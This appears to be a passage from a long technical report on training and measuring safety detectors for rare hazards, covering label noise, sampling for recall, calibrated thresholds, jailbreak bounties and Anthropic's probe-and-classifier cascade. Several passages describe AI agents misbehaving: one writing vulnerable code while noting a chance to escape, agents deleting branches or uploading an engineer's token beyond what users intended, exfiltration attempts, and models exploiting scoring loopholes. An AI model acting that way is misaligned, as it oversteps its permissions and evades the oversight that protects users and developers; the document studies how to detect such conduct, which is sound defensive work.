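- one "large margin" example at (1, 0), with a combined score of w₁
- one "puller" at (γ, 5γ), with a combined score of γ(w₁ + 5w₂)
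- two identical "penalizers" at (γ, −γ), each with a combined score of γ(w₁ − w₂)

The first member alone classifies all four examples correctly, since its feature is always positive. With clean labels, w₁ can grow until even the small scores are well above zero. After the flips, some copies of the large-margin example have the wrong label, and a large w₁ would put them far on the wrong side of zero, where the penalty is very high. The algorithm therefore keeps w₁ small, which leaves the scores of the other three examples close to zero. Raising w₂ is then the most effective way to reduce the penalty, because each unit adds 5γ to the puller's score and subtracts only γ from each penalizer's. Once w₂ exceeds w₁, both penalizers have negative scores, so half of the four examples are misclassified. For example, with the standard logistic penalty, γ = 0.05 and 10% of labels flipped, the best weights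 are about 2.9 for w₁ and 3.5 for w₂. Long and Servedio also showed that stopping the training early or limiting the total voting weight does not prevent this failure.

The theorem describes a worst case, and there is some dispute about which part of boosting causes the failure. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, blame the weighted vote, which forces the algorithm to trade one example off against another. They designed a boosting method that can also build decision trees and other models. They proved that with any of these, it learns the best possible predictor on the same four examples at any noise level, while still using a convex penalty. However, their analysis assumes that the training data cover every possible input, so it offers little reassurance to a developer with 50 hazardous examples.

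Experiments on less artificial data also count against boosting. *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees* (Dietterich, 1999) compared boosting with bagging and with randomization, which makes some of the tree-building algorithm's choices at random. Boosting did best when the labels were clean, but bagging did much better than boosting when a substantial share were wrong.

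One remedy is a penalty that flattens out, so that examples the algorithm cannot fit eventually have little effect on training. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experimental support for BrownBoost, one such algorithm. This approach is risky for rare hazards because an unusual real hazard can be as hard to fit as a wrong label. Another proposal was the "unhinged" penalty, 1 − m, which has the same best solution with or without random label flips. But Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, constructed a simple data set on which a detector trained this way gets half of the examples wrong even with clean labels. This can happen because making a correct score more extreme reduces the penalty as much as moving a wrong score the same distance in the right direction. They acknowledge that the penalty has worked reasonably well on natural data.

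### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often annotators make each error, it can correct the training penalty. Natarajan and colleagues derived a corrected penalty that equals, on average, the penalty that correct labels would give. With a at 1% and b at 0, the correction doesn't change the penalty for examples labeled "hazardous". For each example labeled "harmless", it subtracts about 1% of the penalty that a "hazardous" label would have given the same output. Over the 989,010 "harmless" labels in the example, these subtractions have the same total weight as 9,990 examples, which is the number of false hazards.

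The cancellation depends on an accurate estimate of the error rate. If the developer believes that a is 0.9% when it is 1%, about 1,000 false hazards remain uncancelled, as many as there are real ones. Natarajan and colleagues reported over 88% accuracy on an artificial data set with 40% of its labels corrupted, but that result is little evidence of how well the method works on classes this rare. The correction also requires errors to be equally likely on all outputs in a class, so it does not help with the vaccine questions.

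### Using several annotators

A more direct approach is to have several people or models label each output. If three annotators each independently mislabel 1% of harmless outputs, a majority vote mislabels only about 0.03%, which reduces 9,990 false hazards to about 300. But if all three misread the rules in the same way on another 0.2% of harmless outputs, the vote does not correct those roughly 2,000 errors.

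A majority vote also ignores the base rate and differences in annotators' reliability. The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, accounts for both. It assumes that every output has a true but hidden label and that each annotator has their own fixed false-positive and false-negative rates. The method doesn't need any known correct labels. It first estimates the probability of each hidden label from something like the majority vote. It then uses those probabilities to estimate the base rate and each annotator's error rates, recalculates the probabilities from these estimates, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilize.

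Suppose that the method has found a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and that each annotator recognises 90% of hazards and mislabels 1% of harmless outputs. A "hazardous" vote then multiplies the odds that the output is hazardous by 90 (0.9 / 0.01), and a "harmless" vote divides them by about 10.

| Annotators out of three who vote "hazardous" | Probability that the output is hazardous |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0001% |
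| One | 0.09% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 99.9% |

An output with a two-to-one majority for "hazardous" is still more likely to be harmless.

The model works only if annotators' errors are independent given the true label. If annotators share a misreading, their agreement raises the model's estimate of their accuracy. Hazards are also so rare that an annotator who labels 2,000 random outputs will see about two, far too few to estimate how often that person misses one.

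A developer can record uncertainty about an example with a soft label, a number between 0 and 1, instead of a yes or no. Anthropic used soft labels to train the probe described later. *SafeDream* (2026), a system for detecting jailbreaks during a conversation, labels each response with the share of three existing classifiers that flag it as harmful. A response flagged by two of them gets a label of 0.67, so training does not push the detector towards certainty when the classifiers disagree. *SafeDream*'s tests also use the majority verdict of these three classifiers as the ground truth, so a mistake they share would affect both the training and the score, and the tests could not reveal it.

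### Relabelling the suspect cases

In the example with a million outputs, a developer could remove most of the errors by reviewing only the 10,990 outputs labelled hazardous. If the reviewers also mislabelled 1% of harmless outputs, independently of the first annotators, about 100 harmless outputs would still be labelled hazardous, and the share of hazardous labels that are correct would rise from 9% to 91%. This takes about 1% as many reviews as relabelling everything, but it would miss any hazards labelled harmless.

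In *Protect* (2025), a paper on safety classifiers for businesses, a teacher model relabeled the training data. It disagreed with about 21% of the original labels, and most of the changes removed a "Failed" label from items that the paper describes as acceptable. When hazards are rare, most labeling errors are likely to be in that direction, because there are far more acceptable items to mislabel. However, the 21% measures disagreement with the teacher, which can also be wrong, and every classifier trained on the new labels will share the teacher's errors.

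Relabelling a test set carries a different risk, because reviewing only a detector's apparent failures can raise its score but never lower it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a multilingual guard model, reviewed 1,420 cases in which the guard had disagreed with public benchmarks. It sorted these into real errors, wrong benchmark labels and cases that remained ambiguous under the guard's own written rules, then corrected the score for the wrong labels. Some of the apparent failures surely were annotation errors, but cases in which the guard and the label were both wrong still counted as successes. Reviewing a random sample of the cases where guard and label agreed would have shown how common that was.

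### A test with deliberately wrong labels

The most direct recent experiment on safety classifiers is Na's *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026). It introduces LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million parameters that processes the whole text at once and outputs only labels. Na compared it with GuardReasoner-1B, a guard model with 1.24 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Both were trained on the same 127,465 examples. Across 13 public test sets, LeanGuard had an average F1 score of 82.9 out of 100 and GuardReasoner-1B had 82.05, although LeanGuard needs about a hundredth of the computation.

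To test the effect of wrong labels, Na flipped each training label independently with a probability of 10%, 20% or 30%.

| Share of training labels flipped | LeanGuard, F1 | T5 classifier with 220 million parameters, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 80.0 |
| 10% | 82.2 | 78.7 |
| 20% | 81.5 | 77.0 |
| 30% | 80.6 | 75.4 |

LeanGuard lost less than one point for every 10% of labels flipped. With 10% of the labels wrong, it performed about as well as the reasoning guard trained on the original ones. Na did not train the reasoning guard on flipped labels, so the experiment does not show which of the two is less affected by wrong labels.

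The two models had nearly the same F1, but their recall differed widely when Na limited the false-alarm rate to 1%, which is still a loose limit for rare hazards. LeanGuard's recall was 44.8% and the reasoning guard's was 10.1%. Na reports no added label noise in this comparison and attributes the gap to the reasoning guard's scores, which cluster near 0 and 1 and so rank doubtful cases poorly.

LeanGuard's tolerance of flipped labels probably does not carry over to rare hazards either. In an evenly split data set, flipping 10% of labels at random leaves 90% of the "hazardous" labels correct. With 1,000 hazards in a million outputs, the same flipping leaves 900 correct "hazardous" labels and 99,900 wrong ones. The flips were also random, and random errors are the easier kind to tolerate.

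Na tested only single detectors, and only one of the results bears on pooling. When Na sampled the reasoning guard's explanation several times and took a majority vote, the verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. Comparable experiments on ensembles of safety classifiers appear to be rare, if they exist at all, so the nearest evidence is the reward-model study by Coste and colleagues. A useful experiment would train the same ensemble once on randomly flipped labels and once on labels with a consistent misreading, then measure recall on carefully checked hazards. In theory, pooling would help with the random flips but achieve almost nothing against the consistent misreading.

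### Hazards without a clear definition

In the examples so far, each output was assumed to have a correct label, even if annotators missed it. That assumption is doubtful for some hazards. *Misalignment classifiers*, a post by researchers working with the UK AI Security Institute's control team, discusses detectors for intentional misalignment, where an agent attempts an action that it knows violates the developer's specification for its behavior. Whether a transcript counts as intentional misalignment depends partly on the agent that produced it, because one agent may fail a test by mistake and another on purpose, and the two transcripts can be identical.

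The post gives the example of an agent writing code that passes database commands to a library function. The function does not remove malicious input, and the agent calls this a great opportunity to escape in its private notes. The agent then writes the vulnerable code, which is clearly misaligned behaviour. Without the sentence in the notes, the same actions could be an ordinary programming error. More annotators would not help decide which it was, because the transcript would not contain the evidence they need.

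This ambiguity also undermines red-teaming. Testers who search for transcripts that a detector misses will remove the most incriminating passages first and end up with cases that nobody can confidently call misaligned. The researchers contrast this with monitoring for a specific harmful outcome, such as copying a model's weights to an unprotected location, where a simulation can show whether the outcome occurred. A developer can avoid much of the ambiguity by defining the hazard as an action of this sort, but the detector will then miss bad intentions that lead to other actions.

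The researchers ran a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4 on about 3,000 transcripts, with a threshold meant to flag about 1%. They read the 25 flagged transcripts and judged 6 misaligned, 5 false alarms and 14 ambiguous. Precision was therefore 24% if none of the ambiguous cases count as misaligned and 80% if all do. The ambiguous cases included jailbreaks, code with both harmful and legitimate uses, and invented answers to tasks. The post suggests that a panel of ten experts could restrict a test set to cases they all consider misaligned. That would give firm labels, but a detector's score on those cases would not show how well it handles the ambiguous ones.

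Human graders disagree about more ordinary hazards too, as they did in *PreAct-Bench* and in the comparison of seven safeguards discussed later. Measures of agreement such as Krippendorff's alpha are easy to misread when hazards are rare. Suppose two graders each recognise 90% of hazards and mislabel 1% of harmless outputs, independently of each other. If 1,000 of a million outputs are hazardous, the graders give the same label to 98% of the outputs. Yet when one calls an output hazardous, the other agrees only 8% of the time, and their alpha is about 0.07. On an evenly split data set, their alpha would be 0.80. *PreAct-Bench* is evenly split, so its graders would probably have a lower alpha on real traffic.

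## Testing a detector when hazards almost never occur

Even with perfect labels, a developer needs many hazardous outputs to measure a detector's recall, and ordinary traffic contains very few. The false-alarm rate is easier to measure because nearly all traffic is harmless. The developer can run the detector on a million ordinary outputs and review only the ones it flags. To measure recall, the developer must also find the hazards the detector missed, which could be anywhere among the unflagged outputs.

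### How many hazards a test needs

Suppose a detector misses a share p of hazardous outputs. The chance that it catches all of n randomly chosen hazards is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three (3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20). To show that a miss rate is below 1%, a developer therefore needs the detector to catch every one of about 300 hazardous examples. The requirement rises to about 475 examples if the detector misses one, and to about 630 if it misses two. If 1 in 100,000 outputs is hazardous, finding 300 hazards requires labelling about 30 million random outputs. At one minute per label, that is about 250 years of work for one person.

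Comparing two detectors takes even more hazards. A recall of R measured on n hazards has a variance of R(1 − R)/n, and if each detector gets its own sample, the variances add up. Suppose the true recalls are 90% and 93%. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference and accepts a 5% risk of reporting one that does not exist. The difference then has to be about 2.8 standard deviations (1.96 for the second condition plus 0.84 for the first):

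n = 2.8² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.93 × 0.07) / 0.03² ≈ 1,350 hazards per detector

It is more efficient to run both detectors on the same hazards. Only the cases where they disagree then matter, and if d is the share of hazards on which they disagree:

n ≈ 2.8² × (d − 0.03²) / 0.03²

If the better detector catches everything the other one does and an extra 3% of hazards, d is 3% and the developer needs about 250 hazards to compare them. If they disagree on 6%, the developer needs about 515. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 15.6% and the developer again needs 1,350, though the same set of hazards now serves both detectors. Correlated errors limit what an ensemble can gain, but they also reduce the number of hazards needed to compare its members.

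To estimate a recall of G with a standard error of w from randomly chosen outputs, a developer needs about G(1 − G)/(w²ε) labels, where ε is the base rate of hazards (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020, *Needle in a Haystack*). For a recall of 90% and a standard error of 3 percentage points, the sample must contain about 100 hazards, which takes about 10 million labels if 1 in 100,000 outputs is hazardous. The formula for overall accuracy does not contain ε, so accuracy is easy to measure precisely even when it is not a useful measure of the detector.

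### What a review of flagged outputs leaves out

Reviewing flagged outputs takes the least effort of any way to find hazards, but it measures only precision. Suppose a detector processes 10 million outputs and reviewers find 90 hazards among the ones it flags. To look for misses, they also check 100,000 randomly chosen unflagged outputs and find no hazards. The rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 3 hazards per 100,000 unflagged outputs, or about 300 misses in total. Recall could therefore be as low as 90 / 390, or 23%.

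The clean check is weak evidence because it was likely to find no hazards even if the detector had missed some. If the detector had missed 10 hazards, a random 1% of the unflagged outputs would contain none of them about 90% of the time. If it had missed 100, the sample would still contain none 37% of the time. To show that recall is at least 80%, the reviewers would need to check about 1.3 million unflagged outputs and find no hazards.

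With two detectors, a developer can also estimate how many hazards they miss from the overlap between their flags, as ecologists estimate animal populations by marking and recapturing animals. Suppose detector A catches 90 hazards, detector B catches 80, and 72 of these are the same. B caught 72 of A's 90, which suggests that B's recall is 80% and that its 80 catches come from a total of 100 hazards. But this calculation assumes that the detectors err independently. If there were another 100 hazards disguised in a way that neither detector recognises, all the counts would be the same, but A's true recall would be 45% instead of 90%.

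### Spending labels where hazards are likely

A developer can find more of the missed hazards with the same number of labels by reviewing suspicious outputs more often than ordinary ones. This distorts the sample, but the developer can correct for it if every output has a known, nonzero chance of selection. A hazard found with selection probability π is counted as 1/π hazards. Each hazard then adds 1/π to the total with probability π and 0 otherwise, which averages to 1, so the expected total is the true number of hazards. The simplest form of this method, which is called importance sampling, is stratified review, where the developer divides the outputs into groups and uses one sampling rate for each group.

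In the example, a developer who can label 10,000 outputs might choose 5,000 of the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged outputs and 5,000 of the roughly 10 million others. A hazard found in the high-scoring group has a weight of 2, and one found among the others has a weight of about 2,000. Each missed hazard adds about 1/π − 1 to the variance of the estimate, where π is its probability of being sampled, so the precision depends on how many missed hazards are in each group.

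| How the developer chooses 10,000 unflagged outputs | Where the ten missed hazards are | Standard deviation of the estimated number of misses |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Anywhere | 100 |
| Half from the high-scoring group, half from the others | Eight in the high-scoring group, two among the others | 63 |
| Half from the high-scoring group, half from the others | All ten in the high-scoring group | 3 |

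In the second case, the developer would usually find about four hazards in the high-scoring group and none elsewhere, and would estimate eight misses. About once in a thousand attempts, the developer would also find one of the other two hazards, which would raise the estimate to about 2,000. The estimates are correct on average, but almost none of them shows how uncertain it is. By the rule of three, finding nothing in 5,000 of the 10 million other outputs is compatible with about 6,000 misses there. Stratified review therefore finds more hazards than a random check, but the developer can conclude that few remain only by trusting the score.

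The variance of the estimated number of misses is lowest when each output's chance of selection is proportional to the square root of its probability of being hazardous. An output that is 100 times less likely to be hazardous should therefore have a tenth of the chance of selection. If eight of the ten missed hazards were in the high-scoring group, the best allocation would still put about 94% of the labels on the remaining outputs, because there are so many of them. Even this would only reduce the standard deviation from 63 to about 47.

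Pinterest has used importance sampling every day for over a year to estimate what share of views goes to content that violates its policies (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). The system selects items with a probability proportional to their number of views times a risk score, plus a small constant that keeps low-scoring and unscored items in the sample. The score affects only which items a language model labels, and the estimate corrects for the unequal selection.

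Relying too much on the score produces very uneven weights, so a few low-scoring items can dominate the result. Pinterest tracks this with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. The 10,000 labels in the stratified example have an effective sample size of about 5,000. In simulations, Dobi and colleagues found that relying moderately on the score worked well, but relying on it too much sharply reduced precision. For rare violations, they treat the number of positives in the sample as the limiting factor.

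The labels need to be extremely accurate too, since false positives can easily outnumber real ones. Dobi and colleagues give a correction for the measured rate, where f is the labeller's false-alarm rate and r its recall:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

However, if the base rate is 1 in 100,000 and f is 0.1%, a relative error of 1% in f is as large as the base rate. Estimating f that precisely would take about 10 million checks of the labeller's work.

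### Adaptive sampling

The best sampling plan depends on where the hazards are, which the developer does not know in advance. *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2017) proposes an algorithm that learns this as the labels come in. It was designed for entity resolution, which means finding records in different databases that refer to the same thing, such as one product in two shops' catalogues. Very few pairs of records match, just as very few outputs are hazardous.

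OASIS sorts items into strata by score and guesses the share of positives in each stratum from the scores. It then repeatedly draws an item, obtains its label, updates the estimate for that stratum and adjusts the sampling rates. To estimate recall, it calculates an item's sampling rate by multiplying the square root of the item's estimated probability of being positive by the recall if the detector did not flag the item, or by one minus the recall if it did. At 90% recall, an unflagged item therefore gets nine times the sampling rate of a flagged item that is equally likely to be positive.

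On data with about one match per 3,000 non-matches, OASIS needed up to 83% fewer labels than earlier methods to estimate the F1 measure equally accurately. Random sampling often produced no estimate until it had used many labels, because F1 is undefined until the sample contains a match or a predicted match. When the classes were balanced, all methods performed about equally well.

The later method from *Needle in a Haystack* supports more measures, including whole precision-recall curves, and shares information between neighbouring strata. Marchant and Rubinstein found that after 2,000 labels, it estimated the F1 measure at least as accurately as any alternative on six of seven data sets. In one test with 5,000 labels, its estimated precision-recall curves stayed close to the true curve, while those from random sampling varied so much that they were nearly useless.

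Both methods need a useful score to start from. In the OASIS experiments, non-adaptive importance sampling did much worse when the scores were uncalibrated, meaning they did not correspond to real probabilities. OASIS was less affected because it used the labels to correct its initial estimates. But a badly chosen sampling plan can be worse than random sampling, and learning is slow if the score ranks hazards among millions of ordinary outputs.

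OASIS draws a fixed share of its sample at random from the whole pool so that every item has some chance of selection. In the experiments this share was one in a thousand, or only about 10 draws in 10,000. The algorithm also samples the lowest stratum less if it keeps producing harmless labels. The sample would therefore probably miss a hazard that the detector scores as ordinary text. Choosing outputs for review by a different detector's score, or by the highest score in an ensemble, would help if another detector gives high scores to hazards the first one misses, but it would not help find hazards that score low on every detector.

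### Choosing a measure

Research papers often summarise a detector's performance with AUC, the chance that a hazardous output scores higher than a harmless one. AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. Most of this area lies at false-alarm rates that no developer could accept. False-alarm rates from 0 to 0.001% take up only a hundred-thousandth of the horizontal axis.

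As a result, the detector with the better AUC can be worse in use. Suppose detector A scores half of the hazards higher than any harmless output but cannot tell the other half from harmless outputs. Its AUC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. Detector B scores every hazard higher than 95% of harmless outputs but lower than the other 5%, so its AUC is 0.95. At a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, A catches half of the hazards and B catches none. B cannot catch any until the developer accepts about 500,000 false alarms in 10 million outputs.

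| Detector | AUC | Recall at a 0.001% false-alarm rate | Precision at that threshold if 1 in 100,000 outputs is hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 50% | 33% |
| B | 0.95 | 0% | 0% |
| The single detector from the earlier worked example, with normally distributed scores | 0.98 | 10% | 9% |

Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate is a better measure for rare hazards, provided the rate is one the developer could use, such as 0.001% for human review. Setting the threshold also requires a large sample of harmless outputs. Even with a million, only about 10 will score above the correct threshold for a 0.001% rate, so a threshold set from that sample could easily give a false-alarm rate a third higher or lower than intended.

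A precision-recall curve reflects false alarms more directly. But precision depends on the base rate, so a curve from a balanced test set is a poor guide to precision in deployment. The developer can measure recall and the false-alarm rate separately and then calculate precision for a realistic base rate.

*PreAct-Bench* calculates the precision of monitors for a base rate of 8%. The researchers took the figure from studies of malicious queries by users and acknowledge that it is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. They called a monitor informative if it missed no more than 25% of the unethical records and had a precision of at least 70% at that base rate. None of the models in their main comparison met both conditions. Gemma3-27B missed 13.9% of the unethical records but had a precision of 34.9%. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 100% but missed 30.8%.

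Even the 100% precision would not carry over to rarer hazards. The benchmark has at most 1,000 ethical records, so a result without false alarms is still consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 0.3%. At that rate, and with GPT-5.4's recall, precision would be about 95% at a base rate of 8% but only about 0.2% at 1 in 100,000. Ruling out such low precision would require hundreds of thousands of harmless records.

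### Thresholds with a guarantee

A developer who picks a threshold because it worked well on a test set may be relying partly on luck. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use methods that choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee from calibration data, a set of labelled examples that the developer did not use for training. To keep the false-alarm rate below a limit e, the simpler method lowers the threshold as far as possible while

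(false alarms + 1) / (harmless calibration examples + 1) ≤ e

To limit the miss rate instead, it raises the threshold as far as possible while

(misses + 1) / (hazardous calibration examples + 1) ≤ e

Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 1% requires at least 99 hazardous examples, and with exactly 99 the detector may not miss any of them. If the threshold is just below the lowest of the 99 scores, the detector misses a new hazard only if the hazard scores lower than all of them. When the new hazard comes from the same source as the others, each of the 100 is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the chance of this is 1 in 100.

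This guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 examples, the actual miss rate has a 37% chance (0.99⁹⁹) of exceeding 1%. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter method that limits this chance. To limit it to 5%, the developer needs about 300 hazardous examples without a miss, consistent with the rule of three. To guarantee a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, the developer needs at least 99,999 harmless examples with the simpler method and about 300,000 with the stricter one.

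The detectors in the study rescore a response or conversation as it unfolds and raise an alarm the first time the score crosses the threshold. Calibration treats each whole response or conversation as one unit, so the guarantee covers the total chance of an alarm, however many scores the detector computes. The guarantee applies to any kind of score, but an ensemble's average needs its own calibration because guarantees for the individual members do not carry over to it.

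The hazardous examples used for calibration must come from the same distribution as the hazardous outputs in deployment. A guarantee calibrated on last month's hazards may fail when attackers change their methods. The base rate does not have to match, because the miss-rate formula uses only hazardous examples. If 1 in 100,000 outputs is hazardous, finding 99 naturally occurring examples by labelling random outputs would take about 10 million labels.

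Limiting a detector's false-alarm rate does not limit how many hazards it misses. When Schirmer and colleagues used the guard model Llama Guard to monitor conversations between red-teamers and a language model, the false-alarm rate stayed within its limit but recall remained below 80%. Recall came close to 100% on another data set, for which they had a classifier trained for that task. Their tests also used false-alarm limits that are much too high for rare hazards, ranging from 5% to 50% in an experiment with mathematical answers.

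### Artificial hazards as substitutes

Because natural hazards are scarce, developers often test on hazards produced by people or models. A thousand synthetic examples give a precise estimate of recall on hazards of that kind, but recall on natural hazards may be very different. Suppose a detector catches 95% of synthetic hazards and of the natural ones that resemble them, but only 20% of natural hazards that take a form missing from the test. If half of natural hazards take that form, recall in deployment is 57.5%. Adding more synthetic examples of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

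A safeguard's measured miss rate can vary widely with the positives used to test it. Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents did more than the user intended, such as deleting remote code branches after misreading an instruction or uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. It used real cases of this kind to test auto mode, a setting in its coding tool Claude Code that lets a two-stage classifier approve actions in place of the user. According to a summary by the blog gu-log (2026), the full system missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions but only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to exfiltrate data. Its false-alarm rate was 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls.

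The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 real cases, but its 95% range, roughly 9% to 30%, excludes 5.7%, so the difference between the two rates is probably not due to chance. It may come from the type of hazard as much as from the origin of the examples, because sending data to an outsider is easier to recognise as wrong than deleting the wrong branch when the user asked for a cleanup.

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, tested Claude Code's auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks. The user's intention was clear, but the instructions did not fully specify which items the agent could change or how much risk it could take. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports the results for 253 actions. A Claude model, with human checks, labelled 142 of them hazardous. Auto mode stopped 27 of these and missed the other 115.

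| Hazards in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Hazardous actions in ambiguous tasks, counting only actions that reached the classifier | 70.3% |
| All 142 hazardous actions in ambiguous tasks | 81.0% |

The last figure is higher partly because some actions, including certain file edits, never reach the classifier. The false-alarm rate in this test was also much higher, at 19.8%. The researchers chose difficult tasks, and over half of the actions were hazardous, so 81% is no better than 5.7% as an estimate for ordinary use. The 52 real actions are the most relevant evidence, though the sample is small.

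Artificial test sets can make hazards too easy to detect. *PreAct-Bench* used a language model to write unethical plans, and the early steps often contained telltale phrases such as "presented as". A monitor could have learned to recognise the phrasing instead of the plan, so the researchers rewrote those steps in neutral language. They still warn that real deceptive behaviour may be easier or harder to detect than their synthetic version.

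Selecting clear cases has a similar effect. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) pairs 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with harmless responses to the same tasks. In one category, models exploit loopholes in how a task is scored. The researchers prompted this behaviour with specially designed triggers and kept an example only if two experts agreed that it was strategic, which excluded borderline cases.

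Testing a detector on the same kinds of examples it was trained on can hide further misses. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on up to 153,581 examples, using types of misbehaviour that are easy to produce. The model improved mostly on similar misbehaviour and did not reliably improve on unfamiliar kinds. A developer can test for this by leaving a whole type of hazard out of training and measuring recall on it separately.

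Red-team examples may bias estimates of recall in either direction. Skilled testers search for outputs that get past the detector, so recall may be lower on their examples than on outputs elicited by careless users. But if the developer has already trained the detector on the testers' favourite methods, the test may overstate recall against attackers who use other methods.

Natural examples can also mislead if the developer collected them from the detector's own past flags. The detector will score close to 100% on these examples because they exclude every hazard it missed. A new detector can match that score but hardly beat it, even if it catches many hazards that the old one missed. An incident log avoids this problem when people discover the incidents independently of the detector, although it leaves out any harm that nobody noticed.

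## Anthropic's combined probe and classifier

In January 2026, Anthropic described a production system that averages the scores of a probe and a separate classifier. The company published the system's cost, refusal rate and the results of paying people to break it, along with the same figures for three earlier designs. Readers can use these figures to estimate how much of the improvement came from combining detectors.

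### The 2025 classifiers

Because real examples of hazardous outputs are scarce, Sharma and colleagues generated training data from their written rules. A language model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests wrote questions for the permitted and forbidden categories, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers used paraphrasing and translation to vary this text, and added harmless prompts and responses to limit false alarms. If the threat changes, Anthropic can rewrite the rules and generate new data. But detectors trained on the same synthetic data share any gaps in it, even if their designs differ.

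The main human test used a prototype. The researchers invited 405 people to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for up to $15,000 each. They estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. No participant got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. One apparent universal jailbreak resulted from a software error that delivered up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a response.

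The prototype had a much higher refusal rate than later versions. A more practical version, based on the smaller model Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the guarded model. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model's own refusals. The version that people tested for 3,000 or more hours was therefore not the one with the tolerable refusal rate. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding flaws, had found one universal jailbreak.

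### From two classifiers to a cascade

Cunningham and colleagues introduced an exchange classifier that used a larger model on the responses than the old output classifier, so it took 50% more compute to run than the 2025 design.

To test the exchange classifier, Anthropic paid red-teamers for answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight. Red-teamers found 13 of these vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against a rebuilt version of the 2025 design, and 2 in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

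The next version was a plain cascade. A classifier about a third the size of the main one screened all traffic and passed on about 10% of it. This design used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, although a newer, more efficient main classifier would have reduced compute threefold without any cascade. The screening classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it ran on all traffic. An earlier abstract by Cunningham and colleagues presents this cascade as the production system and describes probes only as an approach the team had explored.

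### How the probe learns

A probe has to score a response while the model is still writing it, but each training label covers a whole exchange. Cunningham and colleagues changed the usual training method in two ways to deal with this.

At each token t, the probe's weighted sum of activations, here from every layer, gives a logit, zₜ, which is the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. A logit of 0 means even odds, 3 means a probability of about 95%, and −5 means about 0.7%. The first change is to average the logits of the last 16 tokens:

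mₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose that 15 tokens in a history essay score −5 and one, the name of a toxin, scores 10. That token alone would cross almost any threshold. The smoothed score is (10 − 75) / 16, or about −4, which corresponds to a probability of less than 2%. Six of the 16 tokens would have to score 10 before the average rose above 0. Dangerous instructions usually run much longer than that, so smoothing removes isolated spikes without hiding most real hazards. In the tests, a window of about 16 tokens worked best. Longer windows did worse, probably because they dilute short harmful passages.

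In deployment, the system uses an exponential moving average instead, which multiplies the previous average by a fixed fraction and adds a share of the new score. The system then stores one number rather than the last 16 scores.

The second change affects how much each token counts in training. The penalty for a smoothed score is the standard one, log(1 + e^m) if the exchange is harmless and log(1 + e^(−m)) if it is harmful. But instead of counting all tokens equally, the loss gives more weight to those with higher scores:

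loss = Σ wₜ × penaltyₜ, where wₜ = e^(mₜ/τ) / Σₛ e^(mₛ/τ)

The denominator adds up the same expression over all tokens, so the weights sum to 1. The temperature τ controls how unequal the weights are. A very low value would put all the weight on the highest score, and a very high value would make the weights equal. Cunningham and colleagues set τ to 1. The following examples, each with 1,000 smoothed scores, show the effect.

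| Exchange | Smoothed scores | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the weights above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, with a brief false alarm | 990 at −5, 10 at 3 | 0.04 | 2.95 |
| Harmful, after a harmless opening | 500 at −5, 500 at 3 | 2.53 | 0.05 |
| Harmful, but missed throughout | 1,000 at −5 | 5.01 | 5.01 |

In deployment, the ten high scores in the harmless exchange would be enough to block it. If all scores had equal weight, this error would barely affect training because the other 990 scores are low. The new weighting gives the ten high scores 97% of the total weight, so training strongly discourages them.

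Equal weights cause the opposite problem in the harmful exchange. Many harmful exchanges begin exactly as harmless ones do, and equal weights penalise the probe for giving such an opening a low score. If half of the exchanges with a given opening turned harmful, training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout that opening. With the new weights, a low-scoring opening hardly counts as long as the probe gives high scores once the harm appears. Scoring the whole exchange low would still incur the penalty, because the weights sum to 1.

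Cunningham and colleagues set every version of the probe to the same refusal rate, so a version with fewer false spikes could use a lower threshold and catch more attacks. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both reduced it most. The best probe used all layers and let through about 1.4% of attacks, while probes on fewer layers let through more.

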